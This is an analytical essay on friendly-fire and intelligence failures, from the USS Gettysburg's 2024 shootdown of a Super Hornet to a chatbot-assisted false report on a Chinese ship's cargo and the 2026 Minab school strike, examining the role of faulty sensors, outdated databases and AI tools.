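In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea for cruise missiles. They shot one down and narrowly missed the other. All four aviators survived. The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, but most were unreliable, and the sailors on duty believed they were working. The officers who faced false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980, by contrast, could check their screens against working sensors.

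The Navy released its command investigation on 4 December 2025, with a short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The full report is 152 pages long, but the Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail on the ship's software in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, but he wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources.

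### Hours of real attacks

The cruiser Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose task was to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships. The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and the Gettysburg arrived four days later. By then the Houthis had tried to hit American naval forces more than 200 times in about a year, according to Marine Corps Times.

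The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was in charge of the group's air and missile defence, while an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026) regards this split as a small but crucial weakness, because firing safely depended on close coordination between the two ships. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, worked from the redacted report and gives most of the times below. They are in Greenwich Mean Time, in which the date was still 21 December.

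| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost its data link |
| 18:17 | Aircraft take off for the group's first strike on Houthi positions |
| 18:21 | A radar aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles, 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft have released their weapons; eight more threats approach |
| shortly after 21:00 | The data link returns |
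| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The Gettysburg announces that it is engaging the first |

The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders kept some of the returning jets in the air to help defend the ships. Hodges told investigators he was surprised by this, and had called his superiors that night to voice concern. Tankers and defensive patrols were still flying after the strike aircraft had landed, but people on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft was back. One of the two Super Hornets was a tanker that had just refuelled the other.

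### Why the jets appeared as unknown

American warships and fighters now use a form of IFF called Mode 5, which sends encrypted replies that only friendly aircraft can produce. According to Eyer, the cruiser automatically queries a target before every shot and cannot fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard works only if the reply reaches the weapon system.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) system on the Gettysburg often did not work. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, when there should have been none. The system failed and had to be reset five more times in the last five hours. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe replies that were out of date, did not appear on the display or did not match the right track. Nobody reported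 the last five failures up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship, but the strike group's staff did not know that the cruiser failed to meet this requirement.

The sailors on duty in the combat information centre didn't know that IFF was faulty either, according to TWZ, although the ship's log recorded the failures.

The second source was Link 16, an encrypted radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange tracks. Each aircraft also automatically broadcasts its own position and identity on it. The cruiser's connection had been dropping out for days and was down for about three hours that evening. The connection came back well before the shootdown, yet the two jets still appeared as "unknown". Eyer had heard both that the first jet was not transmitting on Link 16 and that position messages were getting stuck in the cruiser's software.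 The investigation lists a fault with these messages among the ship's deficiencies, which supports the second explanation.

A third system, Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. Eyer says that it was down on the Gettysburg, that the crew had not reported this, and that a working system would have prevented the mistake. The last claim is probably too strong, because the cruiser had been having trouble matching IFF replies to the system's tracks.

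The cruiser had also turned off part of its main radar so the beam would not harm a helicopter coming in to land. TWZ reports that coverage remained reduced until shortly before the shots. According to Eyer, an operator had received a valid friendly reply from the first jet before coverage was reduced. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming anti-ship missile. The two tracks that the cruiser "detected" at 23:23 may therefore have been aircraft it had already detected, but whose track history was missing. Eyer says that helicopter operations had ended by then, but according to Shukla the helicopter was still approaching at the first launch, so it is unclear when the cruiser regained full radar coverage.

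An E-2D Hawkeye, a propeller aircraft with a large radar above its body, was monitoring the area from overhead. It might have filled the gap, but its radar was having problems too.

Eyer also writes that an operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button, without saying it aloud. The report got stuck in the computer because of a fault that the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021.

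If Eyer is right, one program, Command and Decision, was delaying IFF replies, position messages and identifications from radar emissions. The program helps Aegis manage its tracks, and the Navy had delivered it to the ship without disclosing these faults. A captain who sees no IFF reply, no Link 16 position and no friendly radar signal seems to have three reasons to think a target is hostile. Here all three may have had the same cause, in which case they were only slightly stronger evidence together than any one of them alone.

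### How much a missing reply is worth

The crew did not know about the fault, which mattered because the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on how often the system fails. Suppose 1 in 10 unidentified objects approaching the ships is a missile, and missiles never send a valid reply.

- If friendly jets fail to reply 1% of the time, silence is 100 times more likely from a missile than from a jet. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 11 to 1, a 92% chance that the object is a missile.
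- If friendly jets fail to reply a third of the time, silence is only three times more likely from a missile. The odds rise to 1 to 3, a 25% chance.

These invented figures show how the same blank space on a display can be strong evidence on one ship and weak evidence on another. Someone who had read the log could have made the correction. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigation found that one of the causes was a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

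### Two launches in less than a minute

The first Super Hornet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. At 23:24 the cruiser radioed that it was engaging the track "with birds", meaning missiles. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the target was a Houthi drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

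The Gettysburg fired again about 40 seconds after the first launch. The second Super Hornet was five nautical miles behind the first, at 5,000 feet, and its crew had seen the explosion. They called mayday and considered ejecting, but the pilot switched on the afterburners and waited a moment longer. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's helicopter was also nearby when the missiles launched. Its crew had received no warning, and the flash of the first launch had overwhelmed their night-vision goggles.

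By then, some people in the strike group knew something was wrong. According to Marine Corps Times, the first sign came at 23:25, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track the cruiser had called a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word began to spread of a "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire. But the battle watch captain, who could have intervened on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Eyer says someone on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard over everything else. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

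The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This saves time in a missile attack, but a superior who hesitates in effect approves the shot.

It was probably too late to save the first jet. The first missile hit before the second launch, so it was in the air for roughly 40 seconds at most, and the lawyer noticed the friendly symbols at about the time of the launches. An immediate objection might have prevented the second launch. An order to hold fire might have helped even after that launch, because American doctrine requires crews under such an order to stop missiles already in flight if they can. An order was still needed after the second missile because the cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft, though it did not fire. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic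 night* (2025), the investigation found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said it was wrong given all the information available to him. They also said he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

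These findings are easier to reconcile if the fault lay partly in what Hodges did before that night. At 23:24, his information showed two unknown objects closing on the ships without a friendly reply, after hours of attacks by real missiles. Many captains might have fired on that information. But the investigators concluded that he could have understood and reduced the risks from his faulty equipment and poorly prepared watch teams. Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to exchange data with other units early in the deployment.

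The investigators also found that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also criticised crew members for relying too heavily on what the ship's technology showed them.

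The cruiser and the carrier had hardly practised together. According to Marine Corps Times, one strike group official told investigators that a two-day group exercise had left no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. Members of the carrier's air wing could not remember anyone from the air-defence team attending the rehearsal for the strike. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

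Some of the causes originated higher in the Navy. A senior Navy official said 18,000 posts at sea were vacant, and the investigators thought fatigue might have contributed. Eyer's sources told him the Gettysburg had passed its pre-deployment tests with a performance that would once have failed, because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group.

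Hodges left his command in January 2025. Marine Corps Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him, while Eyer says it did not fire him. The Navy says it has held people accountable but refuses to give details.

The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem had affected other ships as well as cruisers, and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the recent fighting. The repair seems to have become urgent only after an aircraft was lost, although the Gettysburg's log had recorded failures every day.

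The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. Shukla reports that the strike group sharply reduced its flying after the shootdown and adopted more restrictive rules for air defence. Such rules protect friendly aircraft but may also give a real missile more time to reach a ship.

### What had changed since 1988

The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025). Its targets belonged to its own strike group and had equipment designed to prevent this mistake. Encrypted IFF, automatic position reports and shared radar tracks could help identify them as friendly, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes had to identify a foreign airliner from its behaviour and a civilian code. In that respect, the Gettysburg's error is more surprising.

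Better computing also changed where the failure occurred. In 1988 Aegis correctly recorded the Iranian airliner's altitude and transponder code, but the crew misreported or ignored them. In 2024 the computer appears to have failed to show evidence that the jets were friendly, or to have shown it late. Sailors used to automatic labels on friendly aircraft are likely to treat a missing label as a warning, and they have less practice in identifying aircraft without one.

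Eyer says that, with the strike group under attack, its ships were supposed to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Silence therefore counted against an aircraft, as it had under the Vincennes' "unknown assumed enemy" label. Again, people nearby had the right answer but did not insist on it. Hodges did, however, have better reason than the captain of the Vincennes to expect an air attack, because missiles and drones had been approaching his ships that night.

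### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

A larger loss followed on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Three US Air Force F-15E Strike Eagles went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning. All six crew members ejected and survived.

CENTCOM said in a brief statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down during active combat, including attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. Kuwait's defence ministry had at first said only that several American warplanes had crashed and their crews had survived, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

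Anonymous sources familiar with the matter said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible for the shootdowns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed other reports that a single pilot fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. One drone had hit a base and killed six Americans, according to a report cited in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). US Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti fighter because the investigation was still open.

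The anonymous account may be consistent with the official one, since "air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries. Videos showed one of the F-15Es spinning down with its engines on fire and its tail fins missing. TWZ thought that an attack by another aircraft would help explain why everyone survived. Specialists who studied images of the incident later concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The fighter is therefore the most likely cause, but neither government had confirmed this by late September.

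The more important gap is why the mistake happened. Nobody has publicly explained what the shooter saw, whether the jets' IFF was working, or whether Kuwaiti controllers knew where the Americans were. Small Wars Journal's *42 Aircraft Lost in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that a congressional report on American aircraft losses had to rely on news stories and official statements because the Pentagon had not published a full assessment. In September, Valduga still described the causes as only partly known.

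In February 2024 a German warship also fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake, and only a fault in the ship's radar saved the drone, according to Business Insider. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In *Iran war*, Abraham (2026) counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the Iran war.

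None of these shots widened a conflict, but they provide little evidence about the risk of escalation, because an ally has good reason to believe that such a shot was a mistake. The United States thanked Kuwait's forces for their help on the day they destroyed three American jets. A hostile government may see the same mistake as an attack.

### Whether AI would have recognised the jets

The Gettysburg case is a good argument for AI-based identification because the evidence was scattered among people who did not put it together. One operator had seen a friendly reply, another had recognised the radar emissions, and the approach controllers were expecting the jets to land. A program with access to all of this could have combined it in seconds, unaffected by fatigue or fear of contradicting the captain.

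It could also have used the jets' speed and altitude. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly faster and lower than a fighter descending to land on a carrier. In the earlier example, the chance of a missile was 25% once the crew allowed for the faulty IFF, which is still above the 10% threshold for a captain who thinks losing the ship would be nine times worse than a mistaken shot. But if the observed speed and altitude are five times more likely from a landing jet than from a missile, the chance falls to about 6% and the captain should wait. An AI system might help most with this kind of weak but independent evidence, which people under stress tend to overlook.

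The program would have needed data that the ship's computer was not delivering. If the friendly replies and position messages were stuck in the Command and Decision software, an AI system that got its information from that software would not have received them either. It might even have been more confident than the crew, because a system trained mostly on examples with working IFF would learn that a missing reply is a strong sign of an enemy, and it would apply that lesson on a ship where replies went missing every day. Developers would have to train and test it with broken sensors, and it would have to detect which of its inputs were failing at the time.

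Simpler software without AI could have prevented much of the trouble. It could have warned the sailors on duty that IFF had failed five times in five hours, or kept the earlier friendly reply attached to the jet while the radar was partly off. Such a warning might also have made the crew more sceptical of their displays, whereas a confident new label from an AI system could have encouraged the overreliance on technology that the investigators criticised.

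Any correct identification would still have had to reach Hodges before he fired. The lawyer's observation and the radio calls didn't stop the second launch, and another message on a crowded screen might not have stopped it either. A system that automatically blocked the shot would have been more effective, but the cruiser already had one, its IFF check, which failed because the reply did not get through. A second automatic block would help only if its sensor and software did not share the first one's faults. It would also have to let the crew fire at a real missile that it had mistaken for a friendly jet.

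## AI-assisted intelligence in the 2026 Iran war: a Chinese ship and a school in Minab

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, American troops prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American target records still listed the site as a naval facility.

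The crew of the USS Gettysburg had to judge radar tracks in about a minute. The intelligence about the Chinese ship and the Minab school came from documents, intercepted signals and satellite photographs, which allowed much more time for checking. A chatbot produced the false claim about the ship. The false information about the school was older than the software, and people disagree about whether the software made it more dangerous.

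### A question about a ship's cargo

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story of the ship for CNN on 18 September, relying on four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises their account for a shipping news site. It runs as follows:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest, the list of its cargo.
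2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which began to prepare an interception.
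5. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

The uncertainty probably began to disappear when the chatbot answered. Manifests describe goods in commercial terms, and many goods that a nuclear programme needs, such as pumps and special metals, also have ordinary uses. A careful answer would have listed several things the cargo might be. Nobody has published the chatbot's exact words, so it may have included caveats, but if so they did not stop the analyst from sending out a report.

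The second use of AI made the weakness even harder to see. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such reports tend to assume that a trained person has weighed the sources, but a chatbot had done much of the weighing, and officials discovered this only when they investigated.

The mix of open sources and intercepts could also have looked like two independent confirmations. In missile warning, the rule of dual phenomenology works because each sensor reports separately. The chatbot handled both kinds of source, so one mistake in combining them could make the result wrong even if every document and intercept was accurate. In June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's false missile counts with data sent directly from the satellites, but someone who doubted the report on the ship had to go back to the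 original intelligence.

Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so everyone should have been more suspicious of the claim that this one did. The analyst may have had a good reason to ask about this ship, which would make the claim more likely to be true, but a claim this unusual and serious still needed a second check before it went to commanders.

### Who stopped the boarding

Officials caught the error, according to Schuler and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with catching it, but this seems to misread CNN's account, in which an analyst at the special operations command had written the intelligence report.

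Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's report doesn't explain what made the officials check the sources or exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. If a rule required the check before any boarding, a safeguard worked, although very late. If one official checked only out of curiosity, the next false report might get through.

The officials also had more time than most of the people in the earlier cases. The missile operator near Tehran detected PS752 and fired on it 43 seconds later, whereas a cargo ship is slow and an armed boarding takes time to organise. Yet the false report about the ship went uncorrected until aircraft were in the air, which suggests that people spent the extra time preparing the operation and that nobody checked the report's sources when it first circulated.

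CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and AFP noted that its destination was also unknown. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. None of them appears to have confirmed or denied the story since. The head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, had complained of "staff hijinks" with AI in August, before the story came out, but this was not an admission, because he was talking about deepfakes, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

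### What a boarding could have led to

The captain of the Vincennes and the operator near Tehran each fired within minutes at something they had misidentified, and their governments had not planned either attack. Boarding the Chinese ship would have been a planned operation against a vessel from a nuclear power, and of all these cases it comes closest to inadvertent escalation.

The case of the Chinese ship is an imperfect example of inadvertent escalation, because American commanders must have foreseen that China would object to armed troops on one of its ships. But they would have expected to find nuclear components and to face a government with something to hide. If the cargo was harmless, Chinese leaders would have seen the seizure as unprovoked. They would also have had little reason to accept that a chatbot was to blame, since governments in a crisis tend to presume that hostile acts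 are deliberate.

A search that found nothing might have ended with an apology, or it might have lasted longer than planned if the troops were so sure of the report that they concluded the crew had hidden the parts. The crew of the Vincennes had similarly interpreted new information to fit the attack they expected.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The claims about war and extinction are both stronger than the evidence supports. A boarding would have led to war only after several more decisions, and leaders on both sides could have held back, as they often have. Deaths on the ship would have made restraint harder, and the United States was already fighting one war in the region. The risk of a large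 war was probably small, but a false claim about cargo was a very poor reason to take that risk.

### The target record for Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once shared a compound with it. Satellite images and press reports on the American investigation show how the target record became outdated.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
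| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have changed from a naval facility into a school |
| Later years | Analysts review the site several more times, but nobody updates the target database |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States strikes the base and the school |

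The images come from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The rest comes from a letter by about two dozen Democratic senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July. The senators relied on press reports because the Pentagon had not shown Congress its investigation.

The 2019 analyst was right, but the note went into a digital intelligence tool not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so it never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind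 schedule, and Congress's auditor had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence was visible from space, so even the old imagery should have given a careful reader some reason to doubt the label. This suggests that someone trusted the existing record without re-examining the imagery, or that the imagery was not clear enough to correct it.

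In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, Cohen writes that senior commanders approved the strikes despite database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

That rush is hard to excuse. A captain under attack may have no time to check, but a naval base does not move, and the senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. American doctrine also includes an optional check, called target vetting, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would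 be unthinkable.

### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Reports of the number killed differ widely, and some of the figures cannot all be right.

| Source of the figure | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, March | not given | at least 165 |
| New York Times, March | not given separately | 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 168 | 182 |
| Senators' letter, July | about 120 | at least 175 |
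| Bloomberg, September | at least 123 | more than 150 |
| UN mission, as reported in October | not given | 157 |

*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) and TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* give the March figures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's figures, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's.

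Iranian state media counted more dead children than the UN mission counted deaths in total. The senators' figures imply that about 55 adults died, compared with 14 in the Iranian count, so their letter may combine two separate estimates. The later counts are lower and closer together, so the best available estimate is about 157 dead, including at least 120 children. That estimate could still change, because an Associated Press investigation, which 95.5 WSB published as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), found that nobody had a complete list of the dead or knew how many munitions had hit the school.

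A preliminary American assessment in March put the United States at fault, and that main finding has not changed since. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. A general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April, but Central Command kept it, and the military has still not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested that images of American missile fragments might be "AI generated".

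Cohen's sources also said that the military never ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency studies all the relevant intelligence. They linked this to events in 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump and its director lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved, so officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

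EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under that standard, an honest mistake about the building is not a full defence if someone could reasonably have checked. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

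### Maven and the first thousand targets

The argument centres on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the American military. Maven began as a pilot project to classify objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, who has written a book about it, told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the team then pushed for a shared picture of the whole battlefield, which was controversial even among his colleagues. The system now analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, and cites a Reuters report that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

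*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people using them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

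Accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike differ. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime, and investigators believed that Central Command officers had generated the coordinates from outdated data. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's investigation found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline gives only AI as the cause, which the findings do not support.

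Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. AI's role in the Minab strike remains unresolved because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, as EconoTimes noted in October.

The accounts of a human error and of a recommendation by Maven can both be true. Maven could have recommended the site from the official database, and officers could have produced coordinates from the same record, even if the software worked as designed. The official investigation of Iran Air 655 concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. But Aegis had recorded the airliner's height correctly, whereas Maven apparently received a false record of the school. A system that recommends targets without checking the age of its information may be badly designed for the job even if it has no bugs.

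It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The base was an obvious target, and officers working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. In a slower campaign, the strike might have come later, and an analyst might have rechecked the target first. Until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, the best-supported view is that old data caused the error and that people missed it because they were rushing. AI contributed to the haste, though commanders chose how to use the added speed.

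*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined an earlier test of Maven, during the first American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes or in the rules for them.

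### The Pentagon's strategy and its principles

In January 2026, a few weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Schuler describes plans to use AI in tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. According to a memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post, three million civilian and military personnel were to get leading AI models, "at all classification levels". Hegseth said the department would "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

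The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and staff to exercise appropriate judgement over their use. The strategy and the principles are compatible as written, but officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

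The case of the Chinese ship shows why that gap matters. For a chatbot, "traceable" should mean that a reader can follow each claim in a report back to the document or intercept behind it. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo and included the passages it relied on, the matter might have ended with the first reader. The people who send the report out would have to add that information, and a strategy that treats such requirements as bureaucratic barriers gives them little encouragement to do so.

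Traceability alone would not have saved the school, because the system already contained warnings about old data. Commanders judged that speed mattered more than checking. That was a failure of judgement, which is the hardest principle to write into a rule.

Senior officers have been more cautious than Hegseth. Bradley told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how AI contributes to lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). In August he named trust in the data as a coming challenge, partly because enemies may use AI to break into databases and alter them. An enemy who knew that a chatbot's answer could lead to a boarding might be able to provoke one with a forged shipping document, without needing to deceive a radar.

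AP also describes a use of AI that resembles the analyst's second step. In the Iran war, Air Force special operations troops used "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators on the ground. This is useful, because the operators might otherwise have received nothing. But lowering a classification usually means removing details about sources, so the operators get a conclusion with less of the evidence for it, and they can't tell if the bot has also dropped a "possibly".

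### What a human decision covers

A rule requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing in either case. A person chose to send out the report on the ship, and people prepared the boarding. At Minab, senior commanders approved the strikes, but their involvement did not protect the children at the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the school, and he is probably right.

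In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such a rule protects against a machine that fires when no person wants it to, but gives much less protection when people want to fire because of false information that a machine produced or passed on. A leader who ordered a launch because of an AI-written report would not be breaking the agreement. As Keating argues, the incident with the ship shows the limits of this approach.

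Human control of the shot and human checking of the intelligence are therefore separate safeguards, and armed forces mostly promise the first. Control requires a person with the authority to refuse, while checking requires someone who can see the original evidence, has time to read it, and did not produce the conclusion. The commander who approves a strike is badly placed to check the intelligence, because most of the evidence is gone by the time the target comes up for approval. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf described targeting software as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws, feeding into one another, and warned that people tend to accept the recommendations without corroborating them.

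Checking a large number of targets takes a lot of work, but it may take less than one would expect. If a proper review of a fixed target takes two hours, a thousand targets would need 2,000 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in a 40-hour week. That is a modest amount of work for a war that took weeks to plan, though targets that appear during the fighting would still need a faster method.

The United States might struggle to find those analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. AI can make the shortage worse if commanders use it to save staff. AP cites a study in which an Army corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently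 as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. Although software would have done some of their work better, some of those people might have noticed that a target was a school.

### Bad intelligence before AI

Mishandled intelligence is an older problem than AI. The United States bombed North Vietnam in 1964 over an attack that never happened. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," said Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She described a bad officer as one who does not tell colleagues how uncertain the data are, or even ask where they came from.

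The reply fits Minab well. The missed note, the unconnected databases and the optional vetting all came from ordinary institutional neglect, and a ban on AI would not have fixed them. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the military had known about the problem of outdated data for years.

It works less well for the ship. Schneider herself adds that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Without a chatbot, the analyst would probably have had to ask a specialist what the goods on the manifest were for, and the specialist might have rejected the claim. Writing the report by hand would also have required the analyst to decide what evidence to cite. AI removed this work, which is why people use it, but both steps would have given the analyst a chance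 to find out that the claim was weak, even though neither was designed as a safeguard.

AI might also have caught both errors. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to examine. Software that searched every intelligence database for mentions of the Minab site could have found the 2019 note in seconds, if the databases had been connected. A second program, given only the manifest and the intercepts, might have produced a different result about the cargo, although two similar models could easily make the same mistake.

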